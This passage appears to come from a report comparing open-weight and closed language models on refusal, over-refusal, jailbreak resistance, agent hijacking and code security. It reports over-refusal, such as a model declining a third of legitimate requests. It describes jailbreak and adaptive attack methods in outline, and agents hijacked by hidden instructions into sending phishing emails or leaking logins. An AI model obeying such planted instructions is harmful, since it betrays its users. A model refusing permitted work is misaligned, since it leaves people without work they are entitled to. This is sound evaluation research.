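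Some differences remain within single subjects. Kimi K2.5 failed on 24.7% of the chemistry questions, compared with 11.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But DeepSeek-V3.2 failed on only 9.1%, while Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max failed on 22.2%, so open-weight models didn't consistently fail more often than closed ones here either.

The robot test has 3,403 scenarios with explicitly dangerous instructions, for example to mix hazardous chemicals or switch off a safety system. The models rank very differently here than on the general requests. Claude Haiku 4.5, which fulfilled none of the general requests, carried out 69% of the dangerous instructions, the most of any model. GPT-5.2 carried out only 9%, the least. Both are closed, and the open-weight models fall between them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests in chat apparently doesn't reliably make it refuse when it plans physical actions.

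### Requests that state no harmful purpose

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's refusals also depended on the form of the request, in a field where the harm could be much greater. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests how well an agent can develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). In each task, the agent gets a version of V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, with a known flaw and the official fix, and must build the most powerful exploit it can.

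With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Even that would be far below the rate in the other test, where "most" requests were refused. Attackers have no reason to frame their requests as openly malicious, and CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with cyberattacks when a request isn't framed that way.

The two tests differ in format as well as stated purpose. One consists of single questions and the other of long tasks with tools, so CAISI's results can't show which difference matters more. An evaluator could test this by giving the model the same exploit tasks with and without a stated criminal purpose.

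CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed US models on sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 fully answered a much higher share of the questions than the closed models did, and its answers contained more of the relevant details. It answered fewer than the other Chinese open-weight models in the test. The closed models had their filters on, so the result doesn't show which models have better refusal training.

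The French nonprofit SaferAI reports an even sharper contrast. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber operations and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. The article relies on a report by TechCrunch and doesn't give the number of tasks or how either model was configured. It supports the direction of CAISI's findings but offers little evidence of the size of the gap.

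SaferAI's result differs from CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, probably because SaferAI set tasks that measure ability, which usually don't state a criminal purpose. If so, its result resembles CAISI's ExploitBench result, and not all of Claude's refusals are clear successes, since a security researcher might have a good reason to request some of the same tasks.

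*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's institute, UK AISI, similarly reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, mostly on reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Those refusals disappeared after a few repeat attempts, so a test with a single attempt per task would have counted them as protection.

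Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting exploit development and offensive operations in the joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI. In one of ten attempts, the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network. The closed models in those tests ran without their system-level safeguards, so the results don't show how Kimi K3's refusals compare with those of the public versions of Claude or GPT.

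Whether a model *should* refuse such tasks is disputed. The case for refusal is that a working exploit is equally dangerous whatever the user said when asking for it. The case against is that defenders also build exploits, to find out which flaws are serious enough to repair first. A closed developer can partly avoid this problem by checking who the user is. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who all write for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, describe in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* how Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. The developer of a downloadable model can't check anyone's identity, so the model has to decide from the text alone. Refusing exploit tasks then fails defenders, while accepting them also helps attackers.

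### Refusing legitimate requests

Over-refusal tests measure how often a model refuses legitimate requests. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) combines four of them. OKTest uses clearly harmless prompts, OR-Bench uses harmless requests that touch on sensitive topics, and WildGuard uses the kinds of prompts that people really send. XSTest measures refusals caused by a misleading word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a frozen program. A higher combined score means that a model refuses fewer legitimate requests.

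The researchers evaluated 121 models on this and eight other measures, including a safety alignment score, which covers how well a model avoids harmful content. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Model | Type | Safety alignment | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5 | closed | 99.3 | 67.2 |
| Claude-4.5 | closed | 97.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 95.6 | 87.9 |
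| Gemini 3 | closed | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| GPT-oss-120B | open-weight MoE | 98.2 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight MoE | 97.4 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | open-weight MoE | 97.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open-weight dense | 97.4 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open-weight MoE | 85.4 | 79.0 |

Claude-3.5 has the best safety score of the leading models, 99.3, but refused about one in three of the legitimate requests. Most of these requests were designed to provoke mistakes, so the model would refuse far fewer in everyday use. Its refusal of legitimate requests is still a serious weakness that the safety score alone doesn't show.

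The table shows no simple division between open-weight and closed models. GPT-oss-120B, which OpenAI released with open weights, is among the strictest models. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher on safety than Claude-4.5 and refused about half as many legitimate requests. Deniz and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 among the proprietary systems, although DeepSeek has published its weights. The two Gemma models, one MoE and one dense, have almost identical safety scores.

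Deniz and colleagues' figures suggest only a weak trade-off between safety and usefulness. They argue that models with better safety scores tend to refuse more legitimate requests, and that this forces providers to choose between the two. The correlation between the scores for safety and for legitimate requests is −0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.40 to −0.02. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so differences in safety alignment account for only about 5% of the variation in over-refusal. From Claude-3.5 to Claude-4.5, the score for legitimate requests rose by 15.1 points while the safety score fell by only 2.3. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B does worse than Gemini 3 on both measures, so refusing more legitimate requests hasn't made it safer.

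Refusal rates also depend on configuration. Deniz and colleagues left the providers' content filters on and ran the open-weight models locally, so some of the closed models' refusals may come from the filters. Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 shows how much configuration can affect over-refusal.

General tests of over-refusal may also miss problems in specialist fields. The suite in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* therefore includes a separate set of legitimate security questions that a model should answer. Security teams have to examine malicious code, reconstruct attacks and test whether flaws are exploitable, and much of this work looks like an attacker's when taken out of context.

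Hugging Face had to do such work in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The Next Web reports that the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. For a team in that position, a model that accepts exploit-related work and runs on the team's own servers is more useful than a service whose filters may stop an investigation halfway. The behaviour that counts against GLM-5.2 in CAISI's agent test may be what such a team needs. The article doesn't say which closed models Hugging Face had tried or how they responded, so the case is better evidence that open-weight models are useful in defence than of how often closed models hinder it.

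People also disagree about how much weight to give such cases. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't. They disagree about whether attackers or defenders benefit more from a capable model without strict refusals, which a refusal test can't measure.

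### Reading a high refusal score

A high refusal score first of all describes the mix of requests in the test. Suppose that a model refuses 95% of openly malicious requests and none of the exploit tasks that come without a stated purpose. If $s$ is the share of openly malicious requests in the test, the overall refusal rate is

$$0.95 \cdot s + 0 \cdot (1 - s)$$

The same model scores about 71% when the test has three openly malicious requests for every exploit task, and about 90% when it has 19. Reporting results separately for each kind of request avoids this dependence on the mix of requests and shows whether good results in several categories are masking a bad result in another.

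When two models both score above 95%, the difference between them is often only a handful of requests, as with Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reading the failures then makes more sense than ranking the models. One detailed answer about a biological weapon would matter more than six mildly rude jokes, but the model that told the jokes would have the worse compliance rate.

Evaluators who report a refusal score should also report how often the same model, in the same configuration, refuses legitimate requests (over-refusal). Those requests should come from the same field as the harmful ones, because a model that will discuss killing a computer program may still refuse to help a hospital analyse ransomware.

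Mistral claims that Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but the meaning of that figure depends on the requests. If they openly state a criminal purpose, the result is much like that of GLM-5.2, which also refused most such requests but worked on every exploit task it was given. If they include realistic tasks with no stated purpose, 96.6% would be a much stronger result, and the next step would be to check how many security professionals the model turns away.

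## Measuring resistance to jailbreaks

A model that refuses a harmful request when asked directly may still comply when someone uses a jailbreak. The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often jailbreaks succeed. Two evaluators can report very different ASRs for the same model because the figure depends on the attacks they choose, the number of attempts they allow and how much of the model's input the attacker controls.

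### What an attack success rate counts

An evaluator who tries several attacks on each request can count the successes in two ways. Suppose there are $N$ requests and $k$ attacks, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if attack $j$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 if it fails. The ASR per attempt is the average over all attempts:

$$\text{ASR per attempt} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{ij}$$

The ASR per request is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds:

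$$\text{ASR per request} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}$$

If testers try five attacks on each of 100 requests, and one attack always works while the other four never do, the ASR is 20% per attempt but 100% per request. A person who wants a harmful answer needs only one attack to work, so the per-request figure is closer to the real danger. Some large comparisons report only the per-attempt figure, which can make a model that one attack reliably defeats look fairly safe.

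Neither figure means much without the model's compliance rate on the same requests when no jailbreak is used. If a model already answers 25% of them, an attack success rate (ASR) of 25% suggests that the attack added nothing. An ASR should also be reported with the number of attempts allowed, since repeated attempts raise it, often steeply.

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. Someone using a chat website controls only their own messages, while someone using the developer's API can usually write the system prompt too. Someone who has downloaded the weights controls the whole input, can calculate which changes to it would push the model towards an answer, and can also alter the weights. Evaluators who compare open-weight and closed models usually treat both as black boxes, where the attacker only sends text and reads the reply. This is realistic for a closed model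 but leaves out the strongest attacks on an open-weight one.

### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is a fixed, published jailbreak that the evaluator applies unchanged to every model. It takes few resources to run, and another team can repeat it exactly. But developers read the same publications and can train a model to refuse that one jailbreak. The model will then score well whether or not it resists any others.

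An adaptive attack changes in response to the tested model's answers. The attacker is usually a second language model, which reads the refusal, rewrites the request and tries again. This is closer to what a determined person would do, and a developer can't prepare for the exact wording. But the tested models no longer face identical attacks, so the result depends partly on how good the attacker is. Long searches against expensive models also cost a lot.

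Some attacks fall in between. In one-shot persuasion, for example, the attacker writes a new argument for each request but never sees the model's answer and gets no second try.

### Public jailbreaks against DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

Mixtral's HarmBench scores and Cisco's January 2025 test of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 prompts are now equally dated. Newer models have replaced Mixtral and DeepSeek-R1, and developers have had time to study the attacks.

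NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It reports that the most secure DeepSeek model tested, DeepSeek-R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models responded to 8%.

A difference of 86 points would be far too large to put down to chance, even in a test of 30 requests. But CAISI grouped the models by country, not by whether their weights were open, so its four American models included the open-weight gpt-oss alongside GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4. The 94% also comes from a single technique, which may have suited DeepSeek's models particularly well. The announcement has a political purpose too, and quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to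 look for confirmation elsewhere but not to dismiss the number.

Ten months later, CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were much less one-sided. GLM-5.2 complied with only a low percentage of malicious cyber requests, even under the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks CAISI tried. On sensitive biology questions, it complied more often than the American models, both with and without a jailbreak. CAISI calls it moderately robust to public jailbreaks in both fields, and potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested.

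Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. An attack success rate (ASR) that counts only whether the model agrees to answer doesn't measure this loss. For example, a model might answer 10 of 100 plain requests, with each answer containing 80% of the details a useful reply needs. With a jailbreak, it might answer 15, but with only 30% of the details in each. The number of successes would rise by half, but the useful content would fall from the equivalent of 8 complete answers to 4.5, so an attacker would do better without the jailbreak.

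CAISI tested different companies' models with different jailbreaks, so the drop from 94% to nearly nothing between its two results isn't evidence of a trend. The GLM-5.2 result does show that an open-weight MoE model can resist publicly available jailbreaks.

### Many models under the same attacks

aiXamine, the platform that Deniz and colleagues built, is one of the widest comparisons. It runs 46 tests in nine groups: jailbreak robustness, adversarial robustness, code security, safety alignment, over-refusal, hallucination, privacy, fairness, and how well a model copes with unfamiliar styles of text. The overall score is the plain average of the nine group scores. The researchers made more than 5,000 test runs and, except in one test of factual consistency, used settings that remove random variation from the answers.

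The jailbreak score combines three tests. One uses manipulative instructions and role play, another disguises the request in a code or cipher, and in the third, which is adaptive, a language model rewrites the request. The table lists some of the 20 models with the highest overall scores.

| Model | Type | Jailbreak robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 90.2 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 | closed | 70.3 | 80.6 |
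| Gemma 4 31B | open-weight dense | 73.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude-4.5 | closed | 98.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | open-weight MoE | 91.9 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | closed | 51.4 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight MoE | 51.8 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | open-weight dense | 99.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open-weight MoE | 99.2 | 76.1 |
| Grok 4 | closed | 73.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open-weight dense | 47.8 | 74.0 |

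A model's overall rank is a poor guide to its jailbreak resistance. Gemini 3 ranks second overall with a jailbreak score of 70.3, and only 8.4 points separate the first model from the twentieth. The ranking also depends on the equal weighting. When Deniz and colleagues recalculated it for six kinds of user, such as a hospital or a company that wants a coding assistant, the best model changed in four cases and GPT-4o moved by up to 13 places.

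Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 models score higher than Claude-4.5 on jailbreak robustness by at most one point, but much lower on safety alignment, at 85 to 87 against 97.0. Four Qwen3.5 models, ranging from 9 billion to 122 billion parameters, all score between 98.7 and 99.5 on jailbreak robustness, whether they are dense or MoE.

Such uniform scores, from models that do noticeably worse on the safety alignment tests, suggest that Alibaba may have trained the whole family against this kind of attack. At least one of the three jailbreak tests uses the early AdvBench requests, which any developer can download. Deniz and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Another possible explanation is that the jailbreak and safety alignment scores aren't comparable, because they use different requests and graders. Testing the models with new attacks on new requests would help decide between these explanations.

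Jailbreak robustness was also the least consistent of the nine scores. Within a single test, the average model's best and worst categories differed by 47 points, compared with about 17 points in the safety alignment tests. A model that resists one style of jailbreak may easily fall to another, which an average over styles does not show.

Models with better jailbreak scores tended to refuse more legitimate requests. The correlation is −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20), which is stronger than for safety alignment but accounts for only about 15% of the variation.

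aiXamine's "adversarial robustness" score is easy to confuse with jailbreak resistance. It measures whether small changes of wording make a model fail at ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Deniz and colleagues' most dramatic finding, a fall from 56.9 to 2.6 between a base model and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, concerns this score. It isn't evidence that the second model is 20 times easier to jailbreak.

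In ForesightSafety Bench, Tong and colleagues applied five jailbreak methods to the general harmful requests they had also sent without a jailbreak. The results are consistent with 1,500 attempts per model, five on each of 300 requests. The table gives the percentage of failures.

| Model | Type | General requests, plain | General requests, attacked | Science questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
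| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 0.00 | 0.07 | 1.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 2.00 | 0.27 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | closed | 3.33 | 1.73 | 20.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 4.33 | 33.07 | 51.79 |
| Kimi K2 | open-weight MoE | 1.33 | 18.00 | 37.19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight MoE | 0.33 | 0.73 | 6.17 |
| GLM-4.7 | open-weight MoE | 3.00 | 2.40 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open-weight MoE | 0.33 | 9.60 | 21.80 |
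| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | open-weight MoE | 11.67 | 45.33 | 55.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open-weight MoE | 1.33 | 30.47 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open-weight dense | 0.00 | 4.33 | 52.61 |

How often a model refuses plain requests is a poor predictor of how well it resists jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B both refused every plainly worded general request, but when attacked with science questions, Claude failed on under 2% and Llama on more than half. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 had identical results on plain requests, but DeepSeek failed 13 times as often as Kimi under attack.

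Open-weight models did worse on average. Among the models with results for general requests under attack, the nine closed ones have a mean ASR of 6.7% (median 3.5%) and the nine open-weight ones 13.8% (median 8.8%). But models within each group differ by more than 30 points, so whether a model is open-weight is only a weak guide to its resistance. On this measure, for example, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 is a better choice than the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash.

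Tong and colleagues conclude more firmly from the science questions that open-weight models are more vulnerable than closed commercial ones. The average attack success rates (ASRs) support this, at 30.0% for seven open-weight models and 16.7% for six closed ones. But Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, had a lower ASR than five of the six closed models. The researchers group it with "proprietary or recently released models" that resist well, which makes the difference between open and closed models look clearer than it is.

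The mostly Beijing-based team's finding that Claude was the most resistant is harder to doubt, because a preference for Chinese models can't explain it. On this point, the team's results agree with those of the US government's testers.

Some models failed less often under attack than on plain requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rate fell from 2.00% on plain requests to 0.27% under attack, and GLM-4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview also improved. Tong and colleagues take Claude's result as a sign of a deeper kind of defence. A more modest explanation is that a well-known jailbreak is itself a warning sign, so a model refuses a borderline question that it might have answered if asked plainly. Under either explanation, an attacker would do better with plain requests, so the ASR understates the risk for these models.

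The published averages are also per attempt, so they don't show what share of requests is vulnerable to at least one attack. DeepSeek-V3.2's 9.60% corresponds to 144 successes in 1,500 attempts. If all five attacks succeeded on every vulnerable request, only about 10% of requests would be vulnerable. If only one attack succeeded on each, 48% would be. The same calculation gives a range of 34% to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 2% to 4% for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 is the most resistant of the three even at the top of its range, but the other two ranges overlap, so DeepSeek-V3.2 could have more vulnerable requests than Gemini 2.5 Flash despite its much lower average. Someone who tries all five attacks may also succeed far more often than the averages suggest.

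### Closed models under adaptive attack

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's closed models under adaptive attack, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Another language model carried out all the attacks, with no human expert involved. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful.

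| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, all requests | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive search, answered requests only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One-shot persuasion, all requests | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| One-shot persuasion, answered requests only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Static obfuscation, all attempts | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

These are some of the most heavily tested closed models, yet an automated attacker still got harmful answers to about 5% to 9% of requests. The higher figures of 10 to 12% exclude cases in which the model returned nothing. Fable 5 returned nothing in about half of its adaptive searches, which explains most of its apparent advantage over Opus 4.8 in those searches. The rate for all requests is the right one for estimating what an attacker can obtain, because an empty response is useless, while the rate for answered requests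 is better for judging how the model behaves when it responds.

Static obfuscation rarely worked against Opus 4.8, and adaptive search succeeded 50 times as often per attempt. Part of this gap arises because each request was disguised in six fixed ways, and each disguise counted as a separate attempt. But even if all 80 static successes were on different requests, static obfuscation would have worked on only 1% of requests. An evaluator who used only static obfuscation would have concluded that Opus 4.8 was practically immune to jailbreaks.

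The three models failed on different subjects, so organizations with different risks could reasonably prefer different models. With search and persuasion attacks pooled, Opus 4.8 failed on 26.7% of attempts involving phishing and ransomware, while the two Fable models failed on none or almost none. Fable 5.1 failed on 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation. Fable 5 was the most robust overall but the worst of the three on misinformation.

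Fable 5.1 is newer than Fable 5 and did worse, but how much worse is uncertain, because Franco used a different attacker model for it. A stronger attacker would raise the attack success rate without any change in the model's defences. There is some evidence that this doesn't explain the whole difference. Under adaptive search, the success rate on child safety fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker shouldn't lower it. Franco also argues that the gap under search is zero once empty responses are left out, but 9.7% and 12.1% aren't equal. Franco's advice to trust the direction of the difference but not its size seems right. Running Fable 5 against the newer attacker would show how much of the difference comes from the change of attacker.

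Franco tested no open-weight model, so these figures give no safety gap.

Closed models also vary widely in how much they cost to jailbreak. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

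FAR.AI's and Franco's results for Fable 5 are compatible because they measure different things. Franco's attacker looked for a separate wording for each request and succeeded on 5% of them, while FAR.AI looked for one reusable attack that would work on more than 75%. A model can have no such universal jailbreak and still be vulnerable to a patient attacker on a few individual requests. A universal jailbreak matters more for large-scale misuse, because a person who has one needs no further skill, but individual successes matter more when a single answer could do great harm.

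### Why the results for open-weight models disagree

Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct request but complied with 98 to 100% of requests under attack. Tong and colleagues reported an average of 9.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2, CAISI reported 94% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, and DeepSeek-R1 scored about half marks on aiXamine. Some of these versions may be safer than others, but the methods differ so much that all four results could be correct even if DeepSeek's safeguards had hardly changed.

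Averaging accounts for part of the difference. If a single attack had produced all 144 successes against DeepSeek-V3.2, it would have worked on 48% of the requests, five times the published average but still only half the rate Struppek and colleagues report. The rest must come from stronger attacks, easier requests, more generous grading or a weaker model, and the published figures can't show which.

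Attack strength probably has the largest effect on a model's score. In Franco's results, Opus 4.8 looks almost immune or moderately vulnerable depending on whether the attacker can react to a refusal. An open-weight model that scores well against public jailbreaks may likewise look more vulnerable to an attacker who can adapt. CAISI called GLM-5.2 moderately robust, but only against public jailbreaks, and did not test its safeguards against adaptive ones.

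A developer's knowledge of the attacks has a similar effect. An attack that was new when one model came out may be in the training data of the next. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on published jailbreaks, that would be a real improvement, because many would-be attackers use nothing else, but good results on those jailbreaks would be weak evidence of resistance to new ones. Evaluators can check for this by holding some attacks back, as FAR.AI did for its leaderboard, and comparing a model's results on the published and unpublished attacks.

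Using the same prompts for open-weight and closed models doesn't remove the differences in how they are accessed. aiXamine left the providers' content filters on, so some of the closed models' resistance to jailbreaks may come from those filters. If an evaluator lets the attacker control more of the open-weight model's input than a hosted service would allow, part of the gap in measured resistance will come from that extra control.

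Grading can change which model looks safer, as well as the size of the gap. Franco's five judges assessed the same 6,840 suspected successes. The strictest rated 20% of them harmful and the most lenient 66.5%. On search and persuasion together, Opus 4.8's ASR is 10.4% if one judge's vote is enough and 1.4% if all five must agree. Fable 5.1's falls from 9.9% to 4.1%. Opus 4.8 is therefore more vulnerable than Fable 5.1 under the loosest rule but clearly safer under the strictest. Fable 5 is the safest of the three under every rule.

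Franco also read some of the answers by hand, and about a fifth of the confirmed successes began like refusals. The model declined, sometimes with a warning, and then supplied what the attacker wanted, for example as a list of things to watch out for. A grader that reads only the opening lines would count these answers as refusals. If one company's models answer this way more often than another's, such a grader would favour that company's models.

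Deniz and colleagues scored their whole suite with two judge models, whose scores had a correlation of 0.985. This doesn't establish that the judges score jailbreaks accurately. The correlation covers all nine groups of tests together, and some groups, such as privacy and unfamiliar text, have very different average scores, which alone raises the correlation. Two judges can also make the same mistakes. Comparing the judges' scores with human scores on a sample of jailbreak answers, separately for each model, would be better evidence.

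A comparison should therefore test both models on plain requests, a set of static attacks, and an adaptive attack with the same attacker and budget. If the open-weight model does worse only on the static attacks, its developer has probably neglected known jailbreaks, which is fairly easy to fix in the next version. If it does worse only on the adaptive attack, its good scores on published attacks have made it look more resistant than it is.

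### Agent hijacking

In a jailbreak the user attacks the model, whereas in agent hijacking someone else hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document, and the agent follows them instead of doing the user's task. A model can do well against one and badly against the other, so hijacking needs its own score. In September 2025, NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek-R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulated tests, some sent phishing emails or passed on the user's login details. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When an automated attacker tailored its attempts to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones, although this second test covered only one malicious task.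 CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and hijacked every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. An evaluator who collects attacks by breaking a weak model may therefore find that they all fail against a strong one, and overestimate how safe the strong one is. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack but did less well against tailored ones, which is a good reason to test it with adaptive jailbreaks too before relying on its results against public jailbreaks.

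## Measuring the security of generated code

A model that refuses to write malicious code may still produce vulnerable code for honest requests. Claude-4.5, for example, resists jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek-R1, but Deniz and colleagues gave its code a security score of 70.3, compared with 77.1 for DeepSeek-R1. Evaluators therefore have to examine the code a model writes for honest requests.

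### Scanning the code or running it

Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. A scanner such as CodeQL compares the code with a list of dangerous patterns, such as a database command built from text a visitor typed. Scanning takes few resources and works on thousands of programs at once. But a scanner misses any flaw that matches none of its patterns, and it can flag harmless code, such as a database command whose text never comes from a visitor.

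A scanner can miss most of the flaws in generated code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of programs written by the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the programs, while people who read the code found it in 73.84%. The detector in CyberSecEval, a static benchmark from 2023, did better, catching 79% of the flaws that people had labelled.

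A scanner, like a jailbreak grader, can create a false gap between two models that write equally secure code if it detects a larger share of one model's flaws because of that model's coding style.

The early static benchmarks also didn't check whether the code worked. An empty function contains no vulnerability, so a model could get a perfect score without writing useful code. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) found that most studies on making models write safer code still test security and functionality separately, on different datasets.

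The alternative is to run the program. For example, functional tests check that a login page admits people with the right password, and security tests attack the page and check that the attack fails. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui et al., 2025) applied both kinds of test to the same program and concluded that earlier evaluations were seriously inaccurate.

Testing the code by running it can also give wrong results. The tests cover only the weaknesses their writers thought of, so a login page can pass a test for database attacks and still store passwords in plain text. A test can also accept only one particular fix and reject an equally safe alternative. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the security tests for *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* from real software projects, where this is a known risk, so they had people check every test and rewrite those that were tied to one solution.

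Scoring rules can also be flawed. Endor Labs' *Recall, Not Reasoning* describes a task whose scoring allowed up to three failed tests. One program failed two, including the required security test, but still counted as secure.

### Working code and secure code

If $w$ is the share of tasks for which the program works, and $v$ is the share of working programs that fail the security tests (the vulnerable share), then

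$$\text{secure-pass rate} = w \cdot (1 - v)$$

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A solves 60, and half of its solutions are vulnerable. Model B solves 40, and a quarter of its solutions are vulnerable. Each model produces 30 solutions that work and are secure, so both have a secure-pass rate of 30%. But A's working code is twice as likely to be vulnerable, and A produces 30 vulnerable solutions, compared with 10 from B.

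Those programs are the dangerous ones because a programmer notices when a login page doesn't work, but releases a page that works and has a security hole to customers. A team that releases whatever passes its functional tests should choose B, while one that thoroughly reviews every program for security could reasonably choose either model.

Some researchers report the gap between the share of tasks solved and the secure-pass rate. This gap is 30 points for A and 10 for B. Readers can calculate all of these figures if an evaluator publishes $w$ and the secure-pass rate.

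The vulnerable share is a flawed way to compare A and B because they solved different tasks. The 20 or more tasks that only A solved may be harder to solve securely, and they count only toward A's share. Comparing the models only on tasks that both solved removes this bias but leaves fewer tasks to compare.

The number of attempts matters here as it does with jailbreaks. Researchers usually generate $n$ programs per task, count the $b$ programs that both work and pass the security tests, and estimate the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts would be among them:

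$$1 - \binom{n-b}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 100 programs generated for a task work and are secure, the chance of getting at least one of them is 2% when drawing one program from the 100 and 75% when drawing 50. The 75% shows that the model can write a secure program. But this helps little if a developer can't tell which of the 50 is secure, so results for a single attempt are closer to ordinary use.

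### Seven model families on CWEval

CWEval has 119 short tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 types of weakness. In each task, the model receives the start of a source file and completes one function. The task description doesn't mention security. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven families, generating 100 programs per task with each model, or 380,800 in all. Google's and OpenAI's families are closed, and the other five are open-weight.

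Among the newest flagship models, the gap with a single attempt ranges from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both of which are closed. The open-weight flagships DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code, MiniMax M3 and Qwen 3.5 all fall between them, so a customer who chose a closed flagship could get a better or worse result on this test than with any of those five.

The table shows how far each family narrowed its gap between the oldest and newest flagship in the study.

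| Family | Type | Oldest and newest flagship | Months between them | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | closed | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | open-weight | V3, V4 Pro | 16 | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | open-weight | M2.1, M3 | 5 | −5.6 |
| Qwen | open-weight | Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 | 10 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | open-weight | GLM-4.5, GLM-5.2 | 11 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | open-weight | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.7 Code | 7 | −3.7 |
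| Google | closed | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | −2.7 |

Only Google's change is small enough to be explained by chance. OpenAI improved the most but also had the most time, so the table is poor evidence of which company improves fastest.

Google's result also shows why the gap can mislead. The share of tasks that its flagship Gemini model solved rose from 69% to 94%, while the gap only narrowed from about 31 points to 28. Because there was so much more working code, the share of it that was vulnerable fell considerably, from roughly 44% to 30%.

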